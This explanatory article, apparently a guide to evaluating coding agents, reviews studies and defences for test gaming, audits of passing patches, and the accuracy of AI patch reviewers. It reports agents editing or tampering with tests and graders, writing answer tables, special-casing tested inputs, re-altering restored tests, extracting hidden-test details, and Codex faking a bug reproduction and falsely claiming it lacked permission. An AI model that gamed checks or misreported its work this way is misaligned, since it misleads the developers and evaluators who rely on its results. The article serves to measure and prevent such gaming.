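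One task asked for array assignments that can run backwards. A passing patch copied values into the array one at a time while still reading from it. Assigning the list 1, 2, 3 to itself in reverse should give 3, 2, 1, but this patch gives 1, 2, 1. The official tests always copied from a separate array, so they didn't expose the bug. A person reading the patch might easily miss it too, so auditing a passing patch should include running new tests.

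Yao and colleagues used language models to decide what the instructions implied, so the 34.4% depends on how strictly those models read them. The procedure is still practical for a team with few reviewers. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version. It first adds tests for requirements that the official ones don't cover, then audits randomly chosen passes and runs each new test on all the other patches for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the wrong passes at 15.4% of the cost, because different trials often fail in the same way.

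A team can add a second sample of passes that look suspicious, such as those on tasks that almost every other agent fails or those with unusually short transcripts. This sample is useful for finding faults, but the team should exclude it from its estimate of the false-accept rate because it will contain more bad patches than usual.

### Keeping the suite in repair

Someone has to be responsible for this work. Anthropic tried several arrangements and had the most success when a dedicated team maintained the shared infrastructure while product teams and domain experts wrote most of the tasks and ran the evaluations. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks written with Claude Code. A small company may have only one engineer to do all of this, but it should still be clear who decides whether a disputed task stays in the suite.

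When a task is faulty, its owner can repair or retire it. Dan and colleagues added a missing requirement to the instruction if they could state the required behaviour without giving away the solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the revised version from its text alone. They usually discarded a task if its tests needed fixing. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on this work, about two hours for each of the 200 flagged tasks. A team that controls its own tests can repair those too, provided it then reruns them on the reference solution and the unfixed code.

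A sound task may also need retiring if it depends on an outside service that has disappeared or on a feature that the product no longer has. A whole suite needs replacing once agents solve nearly everything in it. CORE-Bench's maintainers planned for this by preparing a private set of different papers, to use once an agent scored above 80%.

Every revision makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. METR's revision in January 2026 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5 could complete rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A team can avoid some of this trouble by numbering each version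 of its suite and saving every patch the agents write. The team can then regrade old patches without rerunning the old agent if only the grader changes, but it needs new trials if the instruction changes.

New tasks come from failures in production. Suppose a customer discovers that the mobile app still accepts an empty password, even though the agent's login fix passed every test. Once the team has fixed the app, it can turn the failure into a task for the agent's suite. It restores the codebase to its state before the agent's patch, keeps the original instruction if that clearly covered the app, and uses the complete fix as the reference solution. The new test must pass on that fix and fail on the agent's old patch. Because the old patch is a confirmed false accept, the team can also add it to the labelled patches it uses to calibrate its model grader, and look for other login patches that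 got through the same gap in the tests.

Complaints are an uneven source of tasks because users mostly report severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong, as Anthropic notes. Anthropic therefore recommends also reading a sample of ordinary transcripts every week. Arize suggests having a cheaper model group similar transcripts and pick out unusual ones, including those where the agent succeeded in a suspicious way.

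## Keeping agents from passing without doing the work

An agent that can run the tests usually keeps changing its patch until they pass. This works well when the tests capture everything the team wants, but when they don't, a patch can pass without doing what the team wants. Suppose the agent working on the login fault can see a test that sends an empty password for Ana's account. It could pass that test by refusing empty passwords for Ana's account only. This is *test gaming*, which means passing an evaluation without meeting its purpose. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising any score without achieving what the score stands for.

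### How a score separates from its purpose

Suppose each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of producing a correct patch, a 5% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes the visible tests, and an 85% chance of failing them. If the agent keeps trying until a patch passes, it ends up with a wrong patch one time in three. On a harder task, where the chance of a correct patch is only 1% but the chance of a wrong patch that passes is still 5%, it ends up with a wrong patch five times in six. Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent reads each failure message and may use it to understand the fault or to fit the patch more closely to the test.

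*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex agent write a C compiler, while a search program kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. Another replaced the compiler with a 2,900-line table of the answers the visible tests expected. The search program chose the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, even though it passed none of the hidden ones.

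The only reason to write that table is to pass the tests. More often, an agent tries to solve the problem but writes code that works only for the tested cases. If it fixes the website's login and overlooks the mobile app's, the patch may pass every visible test even though nothing in it refers to them. The two problems need different remedies, because better instructions and tests help with an oversight, but an agent that is working around the tests may work around the new ones too.

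One way to recognise code written only to pass the tests is to check whether it depends on something true only of those tests, such as the name "Ana". In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 agent runs that were included in an open coding model's training data because their patches had passed the tests. One patch had a special condition for the exact path that a test checked, and another recognised the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers. A third loaded only 400 of a library's 589 lexers (components that split text into meaningful units), which could be an ordinary mistake. A language model judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) to be wrong fixes, and further model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked these labels.

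Gaming isn't always visible in the code, so it helps to read the transcript too. Agents have edited the tests, changed how the program compares values so that every comparison succeeds, tampered with the tools that run the tests, and handed the work to the existing program they were told to reimplement. An unexpected solution isn't always gaming, though. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the evaluation as written, but its solution was better for the customer.

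### The gap between visible and hidden tests

SpecBench measures how far a visible score overstates the quality of a large program. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a system from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

The agent can run a visible suite, averaging 59 tests per task, in which each test covers one feature. The held-out tests, which the agent can't see, average 93 per task and combine the features. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all of this in one query. The specification tells the agent that people will combine features. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

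$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments using Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Most combinations passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible scores hardly distinguished the models. Scores on the held-out tests varied widely, and Claude Code's were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores.

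Larger programs had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points for reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The gap grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size according to the paper's text, or 28 according to its abstract. The text gives this figure for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so the gap in a typical run may grow at a different rate. Code size also explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

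Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that is a rough guide to programming ability. Giving the agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst runs got worse. The best method of choosing between versions depended on the agent. Keeping the version with the highest visible score gave Codex its largest gap, while OpenCode did better with that method than with a branching search.

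Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, which has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

### Whether every gap is gaming

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The usual failure was *feature isolation*, in which each feature works separately but the program can't combine them, and they say this isn't deliberate. These findings don't support their claim that a positive Δ, which they call the "reward hacking gap", reflects an agent gaming the visible tests.

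Combined tests are also harder than single-feature tests, whoever writes the code. Suppose a database handles each of four features correctly in 90% of new situations. A query that uses all four would work only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), even if the agent had never looked at a test. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the combinations were simply hard to implement in the tasks where extra visible tests made no difference.

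The clearest counterexample is a compiler that nobody developed against SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it for Anthropic under human supervision, using as its tests a standard collection of over 900 C programs, all of them valid. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of that gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. SpecBench's visible compiler tests cover features such as arithmetic and pointers, while 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected nothing would therefore have a gap of about 20 points.

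The gap still matters to anyone who relies on the visible score, because a program that can't combine its features is faulty whatever the cause. SpecBench is good evidence that visible tests overstate how well large programs work, but it provides little evidence of how often agents game them. Adding a third suite, with held-out tests that each cover a single feature, would help separate the causes. A drop from the visible tests to the single-feature tests would show that the code was fitted to known cases, and a further drop on the combined tests would show how much harder the combinations are.

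### Measuring gaming directly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions. In the login example, the instruction would be to refuse an empty password, while a test would require the server to start a session when given one. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating them.

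They changed the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change altered the expected result of one test. A "conflicting" change added a second test that demanded a different result from the same input, so no consistent program could pass both. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, they confirmed that neither the official fix nor the unchanged code passed the altered tests.

On ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short, single-file problems, but Zhong and colleagues also gave the agents fewer tools for those. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. SpecBench, by contrast, found smaller gaps for stronger models. Both findings can hold if SpecBench mainly measures whether a model can build a large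 program, while ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when it can't pass honestly.

ImpossibleBench's rates don't apply to ordinary work, where the tests and the instruction usually agree, and the models it tested are more than a year old. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaming on realistic projects that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as rebuilding a payments service. They ran 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each of 20 tasks, for a total of 1,300 runs, and no combination solved more than 30%. A language model then read each transcript and submission and scored how suspicious the run was.

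In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step toward an exploit, and in 10.2% (132 runs) it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. Attempts occurred on 15 of the 20 tasks. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 52 of 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 of 200, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 200. Gaming attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

None of the 132 bypasses found by the model reading the transcripts earned a passing score, but a bypass that got past the graders and that the model also missed would count as an honest pass. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. Even if the model found every bypass, zero successes in 132 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

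| | SpecBench | ImpossibleBench | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Visible tests of single features, held-out tests of combinations | Visible tests that contradict the instruction | Usually some visible tests, with stricter hidden checks |
| What counts as gaming | Any gap between the two pass rates | Any pass | An exploit that a model finds in the transcript or submission |
| Main source of error | Counts honest mistakes as gaming | Creates conflicts that are rare in ordinary work | Misses gaming that leaves no trace |

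### How the scoring rule changes the result

Once a team has found gamed passes, it has to decide how to score them. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness.

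| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The choice also changes how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news report, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It doesn't think the model is far beyond its competitors, based partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't alter its conclusions.)

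Each way of scoring a cheating run has a different bias. Counting it as a failure measures how often the model does the work as asked, but may underestimate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out cheating runs removed all of METR's data for several of the most informative long tasks.

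A team's own suite can show the same effect on a smaller scale. If an agent solves 24 of 40 tasks, games 8 and fails 8, its score is 60% if gamed tasks count as failures, 75% if they are excluded and 80% if they count as passes. It makes sense to report the three counts separately. The 8 gamed tasks may matter more than any of the percentages when a team is choosing an agent to work with little supervision.

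### Instructions and a way to stop

The easiest defence is to change the wording of the agent's instructions. On the short conflicting tasks in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Under the same strict instruction, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate only fell from 66% under a loose instruction to 54% under the strict one. A team should therefore test its wording on its own kind of work.

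Letting the agent stop helped more on those harder tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let it end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Agents with this option do slightly worse on ordinary tasks because they sometimes give up too early, and someone has to spend time answering the flags.

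Asking an agent to check itself for gaming is less dependable. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had models speed up code and counted the runs in which a narrow speed or quality score improved but a more realistic one didn't. Having the model review its history after each improvement reduced the share of such runs from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU code but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithm problems.

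### Hiding the tests

An agent can't write a special case for a test it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on their SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero. Their setup makes the effect look especially strong, because an agent has no reason to try to satisfy a contradictory test it doesn't know exists. On ordinary tasks, hiding the tests mainly turns passes won by cheating into visible failures.

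Hiding tests also has drawbacks. Agents in ImpossibleBench solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks when they couldn't see the tests, because they lost useful feedback. Desai and colleagues found that long projects with no visible tests may need overly specific instructions. They usually give the agent some tests and keep stricter ones for the final score. For the login task, the agent might see the tests for an empty password and a missing field, while the team holds back tests for a wrong password, a password of spaces and the mobile app. The instruction still has to cover everything the hidden tests require. StrongDM's "scenarios" are a version of this approach.

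Making the tests visible but read-only is a compromise. In ImpossibleBench, this preserved honest performance and worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. It doesn't stop an agent from writing special cases for tests it can read.

If a team tells an agent which held-out test failed and asks for another attempt, the agent can start fitting its work to that test, so the test is no longer held out. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. A team can limit this by running the held-out tests only at the end and moving any test whose details it has revealed into the visible suite.

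Property-based tests are harder to memorise if they generate new inputs for every grading run. But the same patch may then pass one run and fail the next, so the grader should save every failing input for someone to examine.

### Grading somewhere the agent hasn't been

A hidden test gives little protection if the agent can alter the program that runs it. Teams usually address this by applying only the agent's patch to a clean copy of the codebase with the original tests, and grading it there. This discards any other changes the agent made to its working environment. It also adds setup time and rejects some correct patches, for example when a patch needs a package that the agent installed but didn't list. The team also needs a rule for tasks in which the agent is supposed to change the tests.

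Restoring the tests may not be enough, because the agent's code still runs during grading. In one SWE-Marathon task, an agent realised that the grader would restore the original test files and arranged for its submission to change them again afterwards. Separate checks on the tests and tools caught this, and the run scored zero. Where possible, a grader should keep the expected answers in a separate process and compare them with the program's output there, so that the submitted code can't read or change them.

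Cutting off the internet stops an agent from downloading a published solution, but every exploit that Desai and colleagues found ran entirely inside the machine. Before releasing the benchmark, they also had agents try to cheat on each task, and they fixed 12 exploits found this way. Some single runs of the benchmark cost hundreds of dollars, and a full set costs tens of thousands.

The copy also has to be clean when the agent starts. Claude gained its unfair advantage on Anthropic's internal tasks from git history that earlier trials had left behind. A codebase restored to an old state can also leak answers if its history still contains the later commit with the real fix. Deleting the whole history is the simplest solution, but it makes the task less realistic because developers and agents use history to find when a fault first appeared. It's better to give each trial a fresh copy whose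 history ends at the task's starting point. Clearing everything else that earlier trials left behind makes each trial slower to start.

### Evidence that the agent didn't make

Agents can also produce misleading evidence outside a formal evaluation. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video recorded in the normal development environment. Codex falsely said it lacked permission and offered a video from a different browser setup.

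The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to produce that result. The video was a real recording, so watching it more carefully might not have exposed the problem.

The safest check is for someone other than the agent to regenerate the evidence. For the login fault, the agent can supply the steps, but the team's own script should start the old and new versions in the standard environment and send the empty password to each. Someone has to maintain a working environment for this, and interface faults are often difficult to script. Luu has also had independent agents check an alleged reproduction repeatedly. He says, without giving figures, that this uses more tokens but substantially reduces false reports. Those agents should run the steps themselves,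 because an agent that only watches the video could be fooled in the same way.

### Auditing passes for gaming

Some gaming will get past all of these defences, so a team still needs to audit a sample of passes. Yao and colleagues instructed their auditing agent to look for code in the patch that the official tests never run. Such code can reveal special cases. If a patch has one branch for a user named Ana and another for everybody else, the tests may run only Ana's branch, even though the other branch determines how the product treats its real users.

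When a task has a reference solution, comparing its behaviour with the patch's is cheap. Rajan had a model choose 6 to 12 inputs for each task and ran both the patch and the reference on them. For the 873 training runs, this cost $45.88 in model fees, about five cents each, plus computing time. The differences still have to be judged, because 169 of the patches differed from the reference on a case the issue described, but only 60 of those were judged wrong in the first review.

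Turning a discovered exploit into a reliable test is harder. Rajan found that the reference solution failed 61.9% of the tests a model wrote for this purpose, so those tests would have rejected correct work. Among the tests that the reference solution passed, a model judge was wrong in 16 of 42 cases about whether a test caught its exploit. Running each new test on both the reference solution and the patch that used the exploit shows whether the test accepts the former and rejects the latter.

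A team can also test its graders before any agent uses them by trying to get wrong work past them, though the result depends on which model makes the attempt. Rajan asked two models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Rajan counted any difference in behaviour from the official fix as wrong, so some of these patches may be acceptable. Similar attacks worked on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, after Dan and colleagues had repaired that benchmark. A test suite that withstood last year's models therefore needs testing again with current ones.

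Language models can also check agents' transcripts for gaming, but they miss much of it. On ImpossibleBench, they detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. METR adds that if future models show much less open misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. A team that sees fewer gamed passes after changing models can't tell from that alone whether the new model games less or hides it better. The team can test its auditors by mixing known gamed patches and their transcripts into the audit and counting how many the auditors catch.

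## How well AI reviewers catch wrong patches

Some wrong patches will pass every test a team has, so many teams add an *AI reviewer*, a model grader that accepts or rejects each patch before it merges. With the login rubric, a model only had to answer one narrow question, but a reviewer has to decide whether the whole patch works. Its usefulness depends on how many plausible but wrong patches it stops and how many correct ones it blocks.

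### The Claude 5.5 study

In November 2026 Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches that coding agents had written for issues in Django. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to the stronger SWE-ABS tests and a later check of the labels. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews.

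Each reviewer received the text of the issue and the codebase with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access. It couldn't see the scoring tests, the official fix or anything the coding agent had said about its work. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
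|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

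Every setting let through at least 45% of the wrong patches. Almost all of Opus's improvement came from raising effort to medium, which caught 11 more wrong patches at about 41 cents each. Raising it to high caught one more, for $2.30. Sonnet improved most between medium and high, and Haiku also needed high effort, because at medium it rejected seven correct patches. Haiku at high effort cost about 8% as much as Opus at medium and caught nearly as many wrong patches, though the sample is too small to show that the two are equally good. Sonnet and Haiku returned 15 malformed verdicts, which appear in the table as rejections.

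At low effort, Opus sometimes skipped its reasoning step, and it accepted all 18 patches it reviewed that way, 12 correct and 6 wrong. Its low false-reject rate at that setting therefore overstates how carefully it checked patches.

Opus's verdicts were stable, at least at high effort. When Shen and colleagues had it review 20 of the patches again, no verdict changed. With so few repeats, though, the true rate of change could be as high as 16%.

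### What the reviewers noticed

Reviewers usually rejected wrong patches for the right reason. In 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, the reviewer named the defect that the failing test checks. In 23 the reviewer named part of it, and in 36 something else. Counting rejections of correct patches as well, reviewers gave a reproduction, such as an input and the output it produced, in 216 of 232 cases. Jin and Chen had recommended asking graders for this kind of evidence.

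The reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times, and, more surprisingly, in 111 of those reviews the written feedback described the tested defect. Perhaps the model passed these patches because it treated the issue as not requiring that behaviour. A team that records only the verdict loses this information. A team that also keeps the feedback could have a person check accepted patches when it raises a specific functional concern, but the study doesn't report how often feedback on correct patches raises such concerns, so the number of false alarms this would add is unknown.

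Most of the 27 rejections of correct patches also had some basis. In 18 of them, the reviewer had found a real defect that the official fix shares. However, Claude models classified all these explanations, and no person checked the classifications.

Opus probably remembered many of the official fixes from its training. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced 67% of the fix's changed lines that didn't appear in the issue. This memory doesn't seem to have helped it catch wrong patches. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches on issues whose fix it recalled completely, and 31% where it recalled only part of the fix. It may have compared the patch with the fix it remembered instead of checking the code, or the issues it remembered may have been harder to review. It would have no such memory of a company's private code.

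### Whether the wrong patches were wrong

The study has several ordinary weaknesses. Shen and colleagues preregistered only the Opus part, filing its hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They used one codebase and corrected 11 labels after the reviews were in, though the original labels lead to the same decisions on their hypotheses. Two of the three authors are involved in Trust My Bot, a product that puts an AI reviewer in front of every change. This conflict of interest is less worrying because the results are unfavorable to AI reviewers.

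The labels are a bigger problem. Of the 55 patches labelled wrong, 32 may have failed over behaviour that nobody had asked for. The issue clearly requires the tested behaviour for only 6 patches and is unclear for 14. The other 3 have no failing test, but a reading of the code showed that they were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 also made these judgements.

Leaving out the 32 disputed patches lowers the false-accept rates at high effort to 35% for Opus (8 of 23), 39% for Sonnet (9 of 23) and 48% for Haiku (11 of 23). With so few patches left, no model shows a statistically supported gain from high effort over low. Of the six patches that clearly break a stated requirement, Opus and Sonnet each accepted one and Haiku accepted two. Six patches are too few to estimate these rates precisely, since one in six is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%.

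Counting the disputed patches as correct would help the reviewers only partly, because it would also turn some of their correct rejections into errors. At high effort, Opus accepted 17 of the 32 disputed patches, and those acceptances would become correct. Its 15 rejections would become false rejects, raising its false-reject rate from 6% to 25% (17 of 67). At low effort it rejected only 8 of the 32, so 7 of the 12 extra patches it caught at high effort would become mistakes. The higher effort may partly have made Opus stricter without making it more accurate.

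A patch can also break something that the issue never mentions, so not all 32 can be assumed correct. The study shows that these reviewers and the stricter tests often disagree, but not how often the reviewer is wrong. *Pramana* (2026) had the same difficulty with panels of AI reviewers on short programming problems. One panel's false-reject rate differed by about 40 percentage points between two benchmarks, partly because the reviewers had found real defects in solutions that passed the tests.

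### Bugs that people confirmed

A benchmark can avoid disputed tests by starting from bugs that somebody found and fixed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built one from 1,000 pull requests in 98 public codebases and another 800 in one company's private code. Each pull request introduced a bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge or that someone fixed later. The AI reviewer, which doesn't know there is a bug, writes comments and ranks them by severity. It succeeds if the known bug is among its top five comments.

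Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in the public code, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on the private code. Yang and colleagues partly attribute the drop to bugs that depend on how the rest of the project works, which a reviewer can't recognise from the changed lines alone. The private code also can't have been in the models' training data.

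These figures look better than those from the Claude 5.5 study partly because the standard is looser. The reviewer never has to accept or reject a patch, and it gets credit even if four of its five comments are false alarms. By a similar standard, Opus 5.5 at high effort named the tested defect in 36 of its 55 reviews of wrong patches (65%), but 14 of those reviews accepted the patch. A gate built on such a reviewer needs a clear rule about which faults should block a merge.

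### What a gate buys

Let $w$ be the share of incoming patches that are wrong, $a$ the share of wrong patches that the gate accepts and $b$ the share of correct patches that it rejects. The wrong share among the accepted patches is then

$$\frac{w\,a}{w\,a+(1-w)(1-b)}$$

The SWE-ABS tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. With Opus at high effort, $a$ is 25/55 and $b$ is 2/35, which gives 8.8%. The result for other mixes, per 1,000 incoming patches, is as follows:

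| Wrong patches arriving | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Wrong share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 23 | 54 | 2.5% |
| 167 (16.7%) | 76 | 48 | 8.8% |
| 500 (50%) | 227 | 29 | 32.5% |

In the middle row, the gate roughly halves the wrong share for about $120 in model fees. It rejects 139 patches, about a third of them correct. Haiku at high effort would cost about $8 and leave a wrong share of 10.3%, but more than half of its roughly 177 rejections would be correct patches. With a better coding agent, correct patches make up a larger share of the rejections. If only 5% of incoming patches are wrong, two-thirds of the patches that Opus rejects are correct, and developers may start to ignore its rejections.

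The number of correct patches rejected is very uncertain because Shen and colleagues had only 35 correct patches. The 95% interval for Opus's false-reject rate is about 2% to 19%, so the gate in the middle row could reject between about 13 and 155 correct patches. A team should measure both rates on its own code before relying on a calculation like this.

The calculation also leaves out what happens after the verdict, when teams often send a rejected patch back to an agent for repair. The AI company Imbue (2026) tested such a pipeline and found that the reviewer's comments were legitimate, but a weaker agent acting on them sometimes changed more than the reviewer had asked for. In one case, the review process broke Claude Opus's correct fix for a colour-conversion bug. Average scores didn't change significantly. Softer instructions to the repairing agent reduced the damage, and rerunning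 the tests after every repair would presumably catch some of the remaining errors.

### Giving a weak reviewer something to check

The Claude reviewers could run code, but Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked what a weaker model that can only read would need in order to judge a stronger agent's patch. They call a requirement *groundable* if an independent check, such as a runnable test, can determine whether the patch meets it.

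One example is a Django issue about making a database filter called `isnull` reject any value other than true or false. GPT-5.4's patch raises an error if the value is `not in (True, False)`. The filter still accepts the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, reviewed the patch five times and accepted it every time. GPT-5.4 had written a test that used the value 1 and would have exposed the fault, but its attempts to run the test failed, and it submitted the patch anyway.

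Organised notes about possible problems didn't solve this. With such notes, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective patches in a set of 122 but also rejected 62% of the acceptable ones. When it also received the results of the official tests, it judged every patch correctly, but this shows little because the same results define which patches count as correct. Given the same results, another reviewer, Qwen-2.5-72B, still rejected 47% of the acceptable patches. In a follow-up check, it usually claimed that the tests had failed while quoting a line showing they had passed.

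A team reviewing new work has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also built a process that creates its own:

1. A program rejects any submission that changes no code.
2. Static analysis rejects a patch that introduces a clear error, such as an undefined name.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a test from the issue and the patch. A program keeps the test only if it fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, rejecting the patch if the test fails and accepting it if the test passes.
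4. If there is no usable test, Llama-3.1-8B reviews the patch five times and the majority decides. It may also answer "uncertain".

On 121 submissions from GPT-5.4, 89 of them defective, this process caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. It was wrong on 33% of the cases it decided, while rejecting every submission would have been wrong on 26%.

Most errors came from patches without a usable test. The automatic steps decided only 36 submissions, about 15 of which contained no changes. The other 85 went to Llama, which made 19 of the 21 false rejects. Guo and colleagues also reran 18 failed tests from an earlier set in accurate copies of each project's environment, but this made none of them usable because the tests themselves were faulty.

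Among the generated tests that ran, failures were more informative than passes. A patch that failed its test was defective 82% of the time, but a patch that passed was correct only 30% of the time, about the same as the share of correct patches among all submissions that changed something. One defective patch passed because its test covered only part of what the issue required. These percentages come from roughly 20 patches, but they support rejecting a patch when it fails a test that has been checked, and not approving a patch just because it passes.

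### Whether several reviewers make the same mistakes

One way to catch more wrong patches is to add reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, proposes replacing human inspection with several agents that must all agree before a patch merges. If three reviewers each accepted 45% of wrong patches and made their mistakes independently, all three would accept only 9%. But the paper concedes that reviewers from the same model family as the code's author may share its blind spots.

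The Claude 5.5 study gives enough detail to check whether two models from the same family make independent mistakes. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes were independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the same patches, but they both accepted 21. Requiring both to approve would lower the false-accept rate from 47% for Opus alone to 38%, compared with 24% if the reviewers were independent. If 16.7% of incoming patches were wrong, the wrong share of accepted patches would fall from 9.1% to between 8.0% and 8.5%, compared with about 5.5% for independent reviewers.

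Some of this overlap may be reasonable, because both models could have been right to accept patches that failed an unfair test. Running the same reviewer again would probably help even less than adding a second model. Opus didn't change its verdict on any of the 20 patches it reviewed twice, and raising the number of votes from five to eleven improved the weak reviewers in Guo and colleagues' study by only one to three points on average.

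Outside code review, researchers have measured shared mistakes with a formula for the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

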